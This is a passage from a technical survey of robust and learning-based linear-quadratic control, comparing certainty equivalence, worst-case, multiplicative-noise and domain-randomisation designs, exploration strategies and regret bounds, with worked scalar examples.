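The theorem does not cover the improved gain, so the paper checks that gain on fresh samples. Its settings keep 98 per cent of the posterior, accept a gain if at least 98 per cent of the fresh samples are stable, and allow 1 percentage point for sampling error, which gives an overall stability probability of about 95 per cent. The theorem's sample size, ln(1/α)/(2ε), appears to be a mistake. It gives 346 samples for a sampling error of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of α = 0.001, but the inequality the paper cites needs ε² in the denominator, which gives about 34,500. The larger sample still takes little computation, because each check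 needs only the eigenvalues of one small matrix. In the paper's simulations on a synthetic posterior, at most 0.3 per cent of 10,000 models drawn without truncation were unstable, far below the 5 per cent that the guarantee permits.

### Treating the error as fresh noise

A faster approach treats the parameter error as if it were redrawn at every step. Control engineers call this multiplicative noise because the random matrix multiplies the state and input. Under this assumption, the average cost has an exact solution that requires no sampling.

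Let C = (ZZᵀ)⁻¹, where Z holds the recorded states and inputs, and split C into blocks C_xx, C_xu, C_ux and C_uu. With a flat prior, the expected value of AᵀPA is ÂᵀPÂ + tr(PW)·C_xx, and the other products in the Riccati equation change in the same way. Define

Λ = R + B̂ᵀPB̂ + tr(PW)·C_uu
L = B̂ᵀPÂ + tr(PW)·C_ux

The best gain is K = −Λ⁻¹L, and P solves the generalised Riccati equation

P = Q + ÂᵀPÂ + tr(PW)·C_xx − LᵀΛ⁻¹L

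As in the one-step problem, uncertainty about B acts as an extra penalty on inputs, and the cross term C_ux pulls the gain towards the recorded inputs. Uncertainty about A now adds a penalty on the state. Policy iteration solves the equation by starting from a gain with finite cost, solving a linear equation for that gain's P, computing a new gain from this P, and repeating.

The cost of any gain under this assumption also has a simple form. Let s be the average of zᵀCz when the gain controls the nominal model, where z is the state stacked on the input. It measures how far the closed loop operates from the recorded data. The parameter error adds noise with covariance W·zᵀCz, which enlarges the states, and the larger states add more noise in turn. The resulting series sums to

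cost with fresh errors = nominal cost / (1 − s)

The cost is infinite if s is 1 or more. If the closed loop visits states and inputs much like the recorded ones, s is close to (n + m)/N. With 60 transitions and six parameters per row, the cost is then about 11 per cent above nominal.

*Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell and Summers, 2020) estimates the covariances with a bootstrap instead of the formula for C. It estimates separate covariances for A and B, so it drops the cross term C_ux. If the errors are too large for the Riccati equation to have a solution, the method scales the covariances down until one exists.

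Gravell and Summers tested the design on a system with a = b = 1 and no penalty on effort, in 100,000 simulated runs. Compared with certainty equivalence, it reduced the 99.9th percentile of the excess cost by many orders of magnitude during roughly the first 80 steps. The improvement was so large partly because the problem had no effort penalty. Without one, certainty equivalence uses the gain −â/b̂, which becomes very large when b̂ is near zero. The fresh-noise design uses −âb̂/(b̂² + β), where β is the variance of b̂, and this gain stays bounded. They report that preliminary results on larger systems were less clear.

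The fresh-noise design can seriously underestimate the danger of instability, because the real error stays fixed and compounds. In the scalar example with â = 1.01, the generalised Riccati equation moves the gain only from −0.0425 to −0.0434, but stabilising the real system takes a gain more negative than −0.05. The variance of â would have to be multiplied by about 7 to reach that limit, and by about 37 to stabilise the whole 95 per cent interval.

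Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2020), in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise*, work out how much protection against constant errors the fresh-noise assumption provides. Suppose a one-state closed loop with coefficient M keeps a finite state variance under multiplicative noise of variance α. It then remains stable under any constant error of size up to

√(M² + α) − |M|

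For small α this is roughly α/(2|M|), so the guaranteed margin shrinks with the variance of the error, not its standard deviation. With M = 0.967 and the posterior variance of 0.0015, the margin is 0.0008, about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of â. Gravell and colleagues also derive conditions for several states, some of which combine the noise with dynamics scaled up by a constant factor. A designer can use such results to choose how much to inflate the covariance.

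The approach extends to systems with hidden states. Gravell, Shames and Summers (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, fit a model from inputs and outputs, then refit it on simulated data to estimate its covariance. Each refitted model has its own coordinates for the hidden state, so they align the models before comparing them. In ordinary LQG the filter and the feedback gain come from two separate Riccati equations, but multiplicative noise couples the equations because the size of the noise depends on the states that the controller produces.

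### Variance penalties and ridge regularisation

Instead of changing the Riccati equation, a designer can add a penalty for uncertainty to the nominal cost. He and colleagues describe a design of this kind by Schwaller, Zhao and Dörfler, which minimises

nominal cost + λ·tr(MΨ)

over a semidefinite program. Here Ψ is ZZᵀ/N plus a contribution from the prior. The unknown matrix M describes the states and inputs of the closed loop in coordinates scaled by Ψ⁻¹. At the optimum, tr(MΨ) is the long-run average of zᵀΨ⁻¹z. With a flat prior, this is exactly N·s.

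The variance penalty is therefore closely related to the fresh-noise design. When s is small, the fresh-noise cost is about (nominal cost)·(1 + s), so the two objectives approximately agree if λ equals the nominal cost divided by N. He and colleagues set λ to 0.05 with 20 samples in their simulations. At the centre of their range of systems, the best cost divided by 20 is 0.054, so their setting nearly matches the fresh-noise design. The penalty therefore has the same weakness against constant errors, unless the designer chooses a larger λ. The main practical advantage of the semidefinite program is that its size does not grow with the length of the recording.

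Ridge regularisation looks similar to a variance penalty, but it changes the estimate, which the design then treats as exact. A variance penalty leaves the estimate alone and changes the gain. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (Zhang, Wang and Jungers, 2026) proves that adding γI to ZZᵀ in a direct data-driven design gives the certainty-equivalent gain for regularised least squares, also called ridge regression. This design is the special case of the Bayesian program above in which the prior is centred on zero and λ is zero. The paper reports that combining ridge regularisation with a variance penalty improved control in a four-state example with ten samples.

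Shrinking the estimate towards zero can be harmful when the system is unstable. In the scalar example, ZZᵀ for the parameter a is about 654 in the 19-step experiment. A ridge term of γ = 25 would turn a perfect estimate of 1.05 into 1.011, and the resulting gain would leave the real system unstable. A prior centred on a plausible unstable value would avoid this.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation also uses sampled models, but it usually relies on gradient descent instead of semidefinite programs. Robotics researchers popularised it for training controllers in simulation for use on real machines. It needs only a simulator that can run many models at once.

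Fujinami and colleagues give a version of this approach for LQR. The algorithm starts from the certainty-equivalent gain, draws a set of models, and repeatedly updates the gain by gradient descent on their summed cost. If the current gain does not stabilise a model, that model's cost is infinite and has no usable gradient, so the algorithm leaves it out of the current step.

The scalar example shows why this can still work. The starting gain of −0.0425 stabilises models with a below 1.0425. Models just below this limit have very high costs and steep gradients, which strengthen the gain. The stronger gain then stabilises models just above the limit, and their costs are added to the sum. With several states, the gradients from different models may conflict, and Fujinami and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm converges.

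They do prove a guarantee for the gain that minimises the average exactly. Let V be the covariance of the sampling distribution, which must be centred on the estimate. With probability 1 − δ, once there are enough data, the excess cost on the real system is at most

8 tr(HF⁻¹)/N + 2 tr(VH) + 16 ‖HF⁻¹‖ log(2/δ)/N

plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/N^(3/2). The first term has the form of the certainty-equivalence rate. The term 2 tr(VH) charges the designer for spreading the samples in directions to which the control cost is sensitive.

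The bound is lowest when V is zero, which is simply certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues want some spread for protection when data are scarce, so they look for the widest distribution that does not spoil the rate. They choose the uniform distribution over the confidence ellipsoid. A uniform distribution over an ellipsoid of radius r in d dimensions has covariance r²/(d + 2) times the matrix that defines the ellipsoid's shape. With their r² = 16(d + log(2/δ)), the charge for spread is at most 32(1 + log(2/δ)/d) tr(HF⁻¹)/N, up to the difference between the estimated and true information. Adding the first term gives a leading term of

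40 (1 + log(2/δ)/d) · tr(HF⁻¹)/N

Domain randomisation therefore matches the rate of certainty equivalence up to a constant, which their bound for worst-case design does not.

The penalty for spread is probably pessimistic. For a narrow distribution, the average-case gain differs from the certainty-equivalent gain by an amount proportional to V. Since the cost is quadratic in the gain, the extra cost should be proportional to V² rather than V. In the scalar example, sampling from a distribution with the posterior variance adds about 0.6 to an expected excess cost of 4.0 after 12 experiments, and about 0.01 to an expected excess cost of 0.48 after 100.

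The width of the ellipsoid still matters. For one parameter and 95 per cent confidence, the finite-sample set extends 8.7 standard deviations each way. A uniform distribution over it has 25 times the posterior variance, so its extra cost is 625 times larger. By the same approximation, this extra cost exceeds the cost of estimation error for fewer than about 1,200 experiments. A designer would probably do better to sample from the posterior or from an ordinary 95 per cent set.

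The theorem does not prove the advantage that motivates domain randomisation. The burn-in it requires grows as ‖P‖¹¹ times a high power of ‖B‖, which is worse than the ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that domain randomisation's true burn-in lies between those of worst-case design and certainty equivalence, and their simulations, described in a later section, support this.

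The designer must also decide whether to keep one set of sampled models or draw new ones at every step. In the scalar example with â = 1.01, a sampled model has about a 15 per cent chance of being as hard to control as the real system. If the designer draws eight models and keeps them, there is a 27 per cent chance that none is that hard. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) draws a new batch at every step, so the gain eventually responds to the whole distribution.

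They prove that this procedure gets within any chosen distance of the best average cost, with high probability, if the batches are large enough. The proof rests on a property called gradient dominance:

J(K) − J(best) ≤ 4 ‖gradient of J at K‖²

where J is the average cost over the models. A gain with zero gradient is then optimal, so descent cannot stall at a poor solution. An ordinary LQR problem has a property of this kind, but an average of several LQR problems can lose it if the models differ too much. The theorem therefore requires the set of models to have a diameter of at most 1 divided by 50,000·J⁶, where J is the LQR cost, and by a further factor that depends on the size of the system matrices. In the scalar example this is about 10⁻¹⁷, far narrower than any real uncertainty. Nguyen-Le and Matni call the condition very restrictive and aim to relax it.

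The method also needs a starting gain that stabilises every model, which a procedure called discount annealing supplies. The procedure first multiplies A and B by a factor small enough that every model is stable without control. It then alternates between optimising the gain for the scaled models and raising the factor slightly, until the factor reaches 1.

The experiments cover far more uncertainty than the theorem allows. Nguyen-Le and Matni balanced a pole on a cart, with the pole's length uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. With eight models per step, resampling took 40.5 seconds and a fixed set took 33.1 seconds. Over 1,000 trials, resampling gave lower average costs and gains that varied less from one trial to the next.

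### Models that no fixed gain can stabilise

All these designs use one constant gain, but for some posteriors no constant gain stabilizes every plausible model. Suppose a is known to be 1.05 but b could be either 1 or −1. A constant gain K would have to keep both 1.05 + K and 1.05 − K between −1 and 1, which is impossible.

A controller with a little memory can handle both models. Let it alternate between the gains k and −k, so that it only has to remember whether the current step is odd or even. Over two steps, the state is multiplied by

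(1.05 + k)(1.05 − k) = 1.1025 − k²

whichever sign b has. Any k between about 0.32 and 1.45 therefore stabilises both systems. Protection on these terms is expensive. With the cost weights of the scalar example, the best choice is k ≈ 0.6 and the average cost is about 1,980, compared with 112 when b is known.

A controller with more memory can do much better by comparing each input with the next state, inferring the sign of b, and switching to the right gain. Its long-run average cost then approaches 112, because the contribution of the first few steps to the average shrinks to zero.

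The controller with the best average performance over the posterior generally uses the system's history, even when the full state is measurable. Gravell and Summers note that dynamic programming could in principle find this controller by treating the probability distribution over the parameters as part of the state, but the calculation is intractable even for very simple systems. Fixed-gain designs are a practical compromise, and they work best when the data already determine the most important properties of the system, such as the sign of b.

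### Rare failures

A controller's average cost can look acceptable even when its cost on a few plausible models is extremely high. With â = 1.01 and the posterior cut at 95 per cent, the average-case gain has an average cost of 79 over the plausible models and a highest cost of about 390, while the worst-case cost design has an average of 107 and a highest cost of 187. With the cut at 99.9 per cent, the average-case gain has an average cost of 96, but its cost at the upper end of the interval is about 7,000 because the closed loop there is barely stable.

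Fujinami and colleagues say the same problem keeps them from proving a better burn-in theorem. They cannot rule out that a gain designed for a wide distribution performs well on most models but very badly near the true one.

Good performance on some models cannot compensate for instability on others, because the exact average cost is finite only if the unstable models have probability zero. The remaining risk comes from nearly unstable models inside the cut-off and from anything outside it. By Markov's inequality, at most 5 per cent of the distribution can have a cost more than 20 times the average. If the posterior is accurate, the real system has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among those models.

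These protections weaken when the designer works with samples, because a finite set can miss the dangerous models. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the sampling check described for certainty equivalence on the final gain, using fresh samples. If the gain stabilises all of 1,000 new models, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails to stabilise at most 0.3 per cent of the distribution.

PAC-Bayes bounds provide a guarantee without a separate test set. They apply to a randomised controller, which draws its gain from a distribution q, and they need a cost that stays between 0 and 1. The designer can cap and rescale the control cost, or use 1 for an unstable closed loop and 0 for a stable one. With probability 1 − δ over N sampled models,

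true average ≤ sample average + √( [KL(q‖p) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

where p is a distribution over gains that the designer fixed before seeing the samples, and KL(q‖p) measures how far q has moved from it. The bound holds for every q at once, so the designer can minimise its right-hand side directly. With 1,000 samples, a KL term of 5 and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is 0.08. That is much looser than the 0.3 per cent from fresh samples, which cost almost nothing to draw from a posterior. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when each sample is a real machine or environment and the designer can't afford to set any aside.

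A designer who wants more protection can minimise the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction of models, such as the worst 5 per cent. At 100 per cent this is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. The designer can also minimise the average cost while requiring stability over a larger set of models, which makes safety depend less on the cut-off.

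Every design still requires a choice of distribution. He et al. prove a lower bound on the excess cost averaged over a range of systems. Once a controller is close to that bound, any further improvement on some systems raises the cost on others, which they call the waterbed effect. In their LQR simulations, a Gaussian prior performed better than a uniform one near the centre of the range and worse near its boundary. An average-case design therefore gives the least protection to systems the designer considered unlikely.

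## Gathering data where the cost is sensitive

The worst-case and average-case designs take the recording as given, but an engineer who can run another experiment can shrink the uncertainty before designing the controller. The expected excess cost of certainty equivalence is about ½ tr(HF⁻¹), where H is the sensitivity matrix and F is now the Fisher information in the whole recording. The system and its cost determine H, but F depends on the inputs the engineer applies. In control-oriented experiment design, the engineer chooses those inputs to minimize tr(HF⁻¹) within a limit on input energy. Umenberger and colleagues argue that exploration should target whatever improves control, because reducing uncertainty has no value of its own in a control problem.

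### An example with two parameters

A made-up example with two separate states shows how this goal differs from estimating all parameters as well as possible. Each state follows x₊ = x + bu + w, with its own input, its own unknown b and unit noise. Both true values of b are 1. Inputs cost nothing, and each step costs 100x₁² + x₂². The best gain for each state is −1/b, and small errors δ₁ and δ₂ in the two estimates of b raise the average cost by about 100δ₁² + δ₂². H is therefore diagonal, with entries 200 and 2.

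The variance of each estimate is 1 divided by the total squared input on that channel. Suppose the engineer can spend a total of 1,100:

| Design | Energy on u₁ | Energy on u₂ | Total squared parameter error | Expected excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest parameter error | 550 | 550 | 0.0036 | 0.18 |
| Smallest tr(HF⁻¹) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0110 | 0.11 |

The second design triples the total parameter error but cuts the expected excess cost by 40 per cent. It gives each channel energy in proportion to the square root of its sensitivity. With two parameters, an even split leads to at most twice the expected excess cost of the best split. With d separate channels, it leads to at most d times as much, and the ratio approaches d as the sensitivity concentrates in one channel. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* proves that in LQR problems the advantage of designing for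 the task can be arbitrarily large.

### When designed inputs help

In a dynamic system, the information gained about the parameters depends on the timing of the inputs as well as their energy. Take x₊ = ax + u + w with unit noise and only a unknown. The information about a is the sum of the squared states. If a = 0.9, random inputs of variance 1 give about 10.5 units of information per step, while a constant input of 1 gives about 105 because its effects accumulate. If a = 0.1, the constant input gives only 11 per cent more information than random inputs, so it is hardly worth designing.

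*High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) compares optimal and random inputs for a learner who must pick the true system from a known list of candidates. A matrix records the information gained per unit of input energy. The limit on how fast any method can learn depends on the largest eigenvalue of this matrix under the best inputs and on the mean eigenvalue under random ones. In one of the paper's examples the two are equal, so random inputs are already optimal. If d inputs unrelated to the unknown part are added, the best design does as well as before, but only 1/(d + 1) of the random inputs' energy is useful. The paper studies identification, with no control cost, but the ratio of the largest to the mean eigenvalue also matters when the cost is sensitive mainly to a few directions.

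The best inputs depend on A and B, which the experiment is meant to estimate. *Task-Optimal Exploration* therefore alternates between estimating the system and applying the inputs computed to be best for the current estimate. The resulting excess cost matches that of an experiment designed with full knowledge of the system, up to constant factors.

### Inputs that both steer and teach

In the cases so far, the experiment ended before control began. If the system has to run while the controller learns, each input affects both the next state and the next estimate. The engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this problem dual control in 1960. The exact solution includes uncertainty about the parameters in the state (see the previous section). Klenske and Hennig point out that this enlarged system is nonlinear even when the original is linear.

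Caution alone is not enough, because of the turn-off phenomenon described earlier. As an extreme, made-up example, let x₊ = x + bu + w with unit noise and no penalty on inputs, and let b be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the designer does not know which way the input pushes. Certainty equivalence has no usable model, and the cautious rule applies no input. The next state then carries no information about b, so the cautious controller's estimate of b never improves and the state tends to drift further from the target over time.

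Suppose the state starts at zero and only two steps remain. A small first input u raises the expected cost of the first step by u² and lowers the expected cost of the second by about 2u², because the controller can use what it learned about b. The best first input, about 0.28 in either direction, reduces the expected total cost only from 3 to 2.97. The reduction is small because only one later step benefits. Klenske and Hennig plot the expected two-step cost for a similar system and also find a minimum on each side of zero.

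They also explain why the calculation breaks down over longer horizons. After one step, the estimate of b is a ratio of polynomials in the first input and the observed state, and the best second input is a more complicated ratio that depends on this estimate. The expected cost includes the average of that second ratio's square over Gaussian variables, and this average generally has no closed form. Each further step raises the degree of the polynomials. Solving the problem on a grid is no easier. For three states and three inputs, the grid would need three dimensions for the state, 18 for the parameter estimates and 21 for the matrix that describes their uncertainty. With ten points in each dimension, it would have 10⁴² points.

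Klenske and Hennig revive an approximation from 1973. The controller plans a trajectory using the current estimates, expands the cost to second order around that trajectory, including the effect of future observations, and searches numerically for the best current input.

### Targeted exploration with a worst-case guarantee

Umenberger and colleagues combine exploration with their worst-case design. Their controller applies u = Kx + e, where e is random noise whose covariance the designer chooses. They divide the running time into intervals and, at the start of each, solve a semidefinite program for the gains and noise covariances that minimize the sum of the worst-case costs over the current interval and several later ones. More noise in an input direction raises the current cost, but it also adds to the predicted information, which shrinks the confidence set in later intervals. The solution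 therefore adds noise only where the smaller set would reduce later worst-case costs by more than the noise raises the current one.

A simulation compared the targeted method with two other controllers on a system with three states and two inputs, over 1,000 steps in ten intervals and 100 trials. One used the worst-case gain with no exploration. The other, called greedy, added as much noise to a robust gain as it could without exceeding the targeted method's worst-case cost for the current interval. The targeted method had the lowest total cost. The controller without exploration often had a lower cost in the early intervals but a higher one later. The greedy controller gained more information than the targeted method, measured by the bound on the largest parameter error, but still had a higher cost, evidently because the extra information was in directions that mattered less for control.

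The program approximates future estimates by the current ones and predicts future data from the worst-case state covariance. That covariance is an upper bound on the size of the states, so the prediction can overstate how much information the experiment will provide. The method's later guarantees therefore depend on the accuracy of this prediction.

Later work addresses these weaknesses. *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) allows for estimates that change during exploration. Its feedback rule is designed before the experiment and includes the change in the estimate as a variable, which the engineer fills in afterward. *Sequential learning and control* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) replaces random noise with a sum of sinusoids. Because a linear system responds predictably to a sinusoid, the method can bound the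 remaining uncertainty before the experiment starts and look for the lowest-energy inputs that meet a performance target. Its bound on the parameter errors still assumes a long recording.

Designing for the worst case can also add unnecessary control cost during exploration. In *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, Umenberger and Schön (2019) minimise the cost of the nominal model and require only stability for the other plausible models. In 1,000 simulated runs, greedy exploration gave a slightly better controller afterwards, but the improvement did not offset the cost of exploring. Their targeted controller had the lowest total cost.

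### Regret and the cost of exploring

Regret is the standard measure of what learning costs during operation. It is the total cost over T steps minus T times the best achievable average cost. Apart from a term that depends only on the first and last states, the expected regret is the sum over all steps of

E[ (uₜ − Kxₜ)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (uₜ − Kxₜ) ]

where K is the best gain. This is the earlier excess-cost identity applied step by step, and it counts deliberate noise in the same way as a wrong gain.

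Some noise is usually unavoidable, because data recorded under exactly u = Kx reveal A + BK but cannot separate A from B. Suppose the controller adds noise of variance s² at step t, having used similar amounts before. The noise adds a cost proportional to s², and the squared error in the poorly known directions is about 1/(ts²). If the excess cost is quadratic in the error, the cost of the step is roughly

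s² + 1/(ts²)

which is smallest when s² = 1/√t. Each step then costs about 1/√t, and the total over T steps grows as √T. If the designer has only a bound that is linear in the error, as in the original guarantee for Coarse-ID control, the expression becomes s² + 1/(s√t). Its minimum is near s² = t^(−1/3), and the total grows as T^(2/3). A designer who tunes the noise to the linear bound explores too much, and pays T^(2/3) even if the true excess cost is quadratic. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants.

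Mania and colleagues proved the √T rate for certainty equivalence with added input noise, up to logarithmic factors. For systems with hidden states, *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) reports the same progression, from T^(2/3) for an earlier method that explored first and then fixed its controller to √T for later methods.

In the scalar example with a = 1.05 and both a and b unknown, adding input noise of variance s² raises the cost by 1,112s² per step. Estimation errors that leave the closed loop unchanged raise it by about 93 times the squared error in b̂. If the engineer knows the running time T and explores at the start, the best total noise energy is about 0.29√T, and the regret from the noise and these errors is about 640√T. That is 0.6 per cent of the optimal total cost over a million steps and almost 6 per cent over 10,000.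 Spreading the noise out as 1/√t raises this regret by about 40 per cent but doesn't require knowing T in advance.

*Task-Optimal Exploration* proves that low-regret strategies are suboptimal for producing a final controller. If the variance of the exploration noise decays as 1/√t, the information about the hardest directions after T steps is only of order √T, so the excess cost of the final controller is of order 1/√T. Constant exploration would reduce it to order 1/T.

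Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that when nothing about A and B is known in advance, no method's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* shows why with a simple two-state example. The first state depends on an unknown input coefficient θ, which is either +Δ or −Δ with Δ = T^(−1/4)/2, and everything else is known. The best inputs for the two systems are small and have opposite signs. A controller that keeps its inputs small learns too little to tell the systems apart, so on at least one of them its inputs are wrong by an amount of order Δ at a typical step. Over T steps, these errors add a cost of order TΔ², or √T. The constant in the proven bound is tiny, and with no effort penalty the bound is positive only after about 44 million steps. It therefore establishes the growth rate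 but is of little use for shorter runs.

### Errors that do no harm

The √T bound depends on a conflict between information and cost. Parameter errors that leave A + BK unchanged cannot be detected under the best controller, and errors in directions where H is zero are harmless. If every undetectable error is also harmless, ordinary operation provides all the information the controller needs. *Polylogarithmic Regret* calls this condition controller identifiability and builds on earlier work by Liu.

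In a system with one state and one input, the condition holds if the objective does not penalize control effort. The best gain is then −a/b, and the invisible errors leave it unchanged because they multiply a and b by the same factor. If the objective penalizes effort, scaling both parameters changes the best gain, and the condition fails. This change is the source of the 93 in the regret calculation for the scalar example.

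When the condition holds, certainty equivalence needs only a short warm-up with random inputs. After t steps of normal operation, the harmful part of the squared error is of order 1/t, so its sum over T steps grows as log T. The paper proves a bound of order log² T. Its algorithm starts from a gain known to stabilise the system, warms up for a number of steps proportional to log T, then refits at regular intervals without adding noise. If the state grows too large or the estimated gain looks implausible, the algorithm returns permanently to the starting gain.

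The paper tests the idea on a pole balanced on a cart, with no penalty on effort. A push accelerates the cart and the pole in a ratio determined by the pole's length, which is easy to measure, so the learner has to estimate only the strength of the push. Over 700,000 steps and 100 repetitions, this learner's average regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound. The regret of a learner that estimated the two effects separately grew visibly faster.

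The log² T guarantee depends on a condition that the engineer usually cannot check before learning, though prior knowledge, such as the exact B, sometimes ensures that it holds. The constant in front of log² T grows without bound as the system approaches one where the condition fails. The guarantee also covers only expected regret. Random disturbances make the regret of a single run vary by order √T even under the best controller, so an engineer watching one machine may not notice the improvement.

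Liu classifies how minimax regret grows for hidden-state systems when the designer knows a bounded family of models that contains the true one. Minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee over the family. It can stay bounded or grow as log T, as a power of T, or in proportion to T. It stays bounded if all the models have the same best controller. For example, if the next state depends only on the current input and noise, the best input is zero however large the noise is. Regret grows in proportion to T if the cost depends on a state that can't be inferred from the sensor readings, and the best input depends on an unknown coefficient in that state's equation.

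Between these extremes, Liu compares how quickly the available information shrinks as two models' best controllers approach each other. If the information shrinks in proportion to the squared difference between the controllers, the regret is logarithmic. If it shrinks as the squared difference raised to a power ρ > 1, the regret grows as T^(1−1/ρ). Thus ρ = 2 gives √T, and one of Liu's families has ρ = 3/2 and regret of order T^(1/3). When the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, with fixed weights, the regret never grows faster than √T. For models specified with exact numbers, a finite procedure computes the rate before any data arrive, though the computing time for such exact algebraic calculations typically rises quickly as the model grows.

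Regret can also grow slowly for some nonlinear systems. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated episodes of a task whose dynamics depend smoothly on unknown parameters. If data from the best policy reveal every parameter, regret grows polylogarithmically with the number of episodes. Otherwise, the paper's bound grows as the square root of that number. The learner explores with a given policy until its confidence region for the parameters is small, then runs certainty equivalence and updates its estimate after each episode. The analysis assumes bounded dynamics and an initial policy that identifies the parameters. The condition that the best policy's data reveal every parameter is stricter than controller identifiability, and LQR with both A and B unknown generally does not meet it.

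### Limits in real plants

Most of these algorithms need a stabilising controller before they start. For an unstable plant, finding one may require much of the knowledge that exploration is meant to provide. In *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) remove this requirement for systems whose unknown dynamics act through the same channels as the inputs. Their controller adjusts its parameters so that the plant follows a known stable model. It keeps the plant stable without exploratory signals, so exploration serves only to improve performance. In simulation, its regret was comparable to that of existing methods when those methods' requirements were met, and much lower when they were not. The designer must still know bounds on the parameters and, in the common case of separate input channels, the direction in which each input acts.

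Safety also limits how informative an experiment can be, because information about A comes from large states. In the scalar example with a = 1.05, the 52-step experiment reduces the standard deviation of â to 0.006, but the standard deviation of the state reaches about 56, compared with 3 under the best controller. Running 43 separate experiments of 19 steps gives about the same precision and keeps the standard deviation of the state near 10, but it takes 16 times as many steps, and the operator must reset the plant before each experiment. Large states and repeated resets may both be unacceptable for a chemical reactor or a patient.

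Actuator limits also restrict exploration, since halving the standard error in a given number of steps takes inputs twice as large. Large inputs can push the plant outside the range in which a linear model fits, so the extra data describe behavior that will rarely occur in normal operation. In a plant with tight limits, the engineer may have to accept slow learning under a cautious controller. The choice of input directions then matters more, because the inputs provide little excitation.

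## How much data makes it safe to ignore the error

With plentiful data, all the designs in the previous sections are close to the certainty-equivalent gain, so the choice between them matters little. Researchers disagree about how much data that takes. Defenders of certainty equivalence cite its optimal rate, but that rate applies only once there is enough data, and critics point to what can go wrong before then.

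### The price of caution and the price of failure

In the scalar example, suppose an engineer repeats the 19-step experiment N times, which reduces the standard deviation of â to 0.039/√N. The alternative to certainty equivalence is the worst-case cost design, which uses the gain for the upper end of the 95 per cent interval. Its disadvantage is the extra running cost when the estimate is exactly right, expressed as a fraction of the optimal cost.

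| Experiments | Unstable with certainty equivalence | Unstable with worst-case cost design | Price of worst-case design | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.2% | 53% | 3 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.01% | 20% | 5 |
| 12 | 0.1% | under 0.0001% | 8% | 70 |
| 30 | under 0.0001% | negligible | 4% | 50,000 |

The last column gives the cost of a failure as a multiple of the controller's lifetime running cost. After four experiments, caution adds 20 per cent to the running cost and removes a 4 per cent chance of failure, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about five times the lifetime running cost. These thresholds are somewhat too high because the calculation ignores the performance that certainty equivalence loses from estimation errors that don't cause instability.

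The amount of data that makes it safe to ignore the error depends on the cost of a failure, even for one system with one unknown parameter. If an operator can switch the plant off at the first sign of trouble, a failure may cost less than a day's running, and certainty equivalence is reasonable after a single experiment. If a failure destroys the plant, the engineer may want a dozen experiments or more before ignoring the error. The calculation also uses the true value of a, which the engineer doesn't know.

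### What the theorems establish

Fujinami and colleagues derive or restate bounds for three methods in the same setting. In the table, F is the Fisher information from one experiment, d is the number of parameters, and r is the radius around a model within which its best gain works for every other model. The entries omit constants and the factors that all three methods share.

| Method | Leading term of excess cost | Burn-in | Computation | With too little data |
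|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N. Proved, with a matching lower bound | ‖P‖¹⁰. Upper bound only | One Riccati solve | Returns a gain without warning |
| Worst-case excess cost | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N. Upper bound only, conjectured to be tight | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r². Upper bound only | Semidefinite programs that approximate the problem | The solver may report that no gain works |
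| Domain randomisation | tr(HF⁻¹)/N. Proved, with a matching lower bound | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶. Upper bound only, with the true value conjectured to lie between the other two | Gradient descent on sampled models, with no convergence proof | Returns a gain, but sampled models that stay unstable are a warning |

"Matching" here means matching up to a constant. The lower bound has a coefficient of 1/8, while the upper bounds have 4 for certainty equivalence and at least 40 for domain randomisation, so two methods with the same entry could still differ noticeably in cost. The lower bound also assumes that the system is stable without control, which excludes the linear system on which Fujinami and colleagues tested the methods.

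If the burn-in column is taken literally, domain randomisation needs the most data, but the simulations below suggest that it needs less than certainty equivalence. The worst-case row covers only the design that minimises the worst excess cost, and Dean and colleagues tested a different design.

### Three slightly unstable states

Dean and colleagues compared certainty equivalence with robust designs on the system of three weakly coupled states described earlier. Each state has its own input, and every six-step experiment starts from rest, with random inputs and noise of variance 1.

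For each number of experiments, they generated 100 data sets and computed every controller from the same sets. They ran each robust design twice, once with the true sizes of the model errors and once with bootstrap estimates of them.

Certainty equivalence stabilised about 80 of the 100 cases after 60 experiments, so the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. When it succeeded, it often had a lower cost than the robust designs. Using bootstrap estimates of the error sizes instead of the true sizes modestly raised the cost of the robust designs.

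A change of coordinates splits this system into three one-state systems with growth factors of 0.996, 1.010 and 1.024. Certainty equivalence fails to stabilise the fastest-growing one if it underestimates that growth factor by more than 0.032. After 60 experiments the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.023, so by a rough calculation this happens about 8 per cent of the time. Estimation errors also couple the three systems, which probably accounts for most of the other failures.

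The same approximation gives an idea of how much data would be enough:

- The 0.032 limit for the fastest part is three standard deviations away after about 270 experiments.
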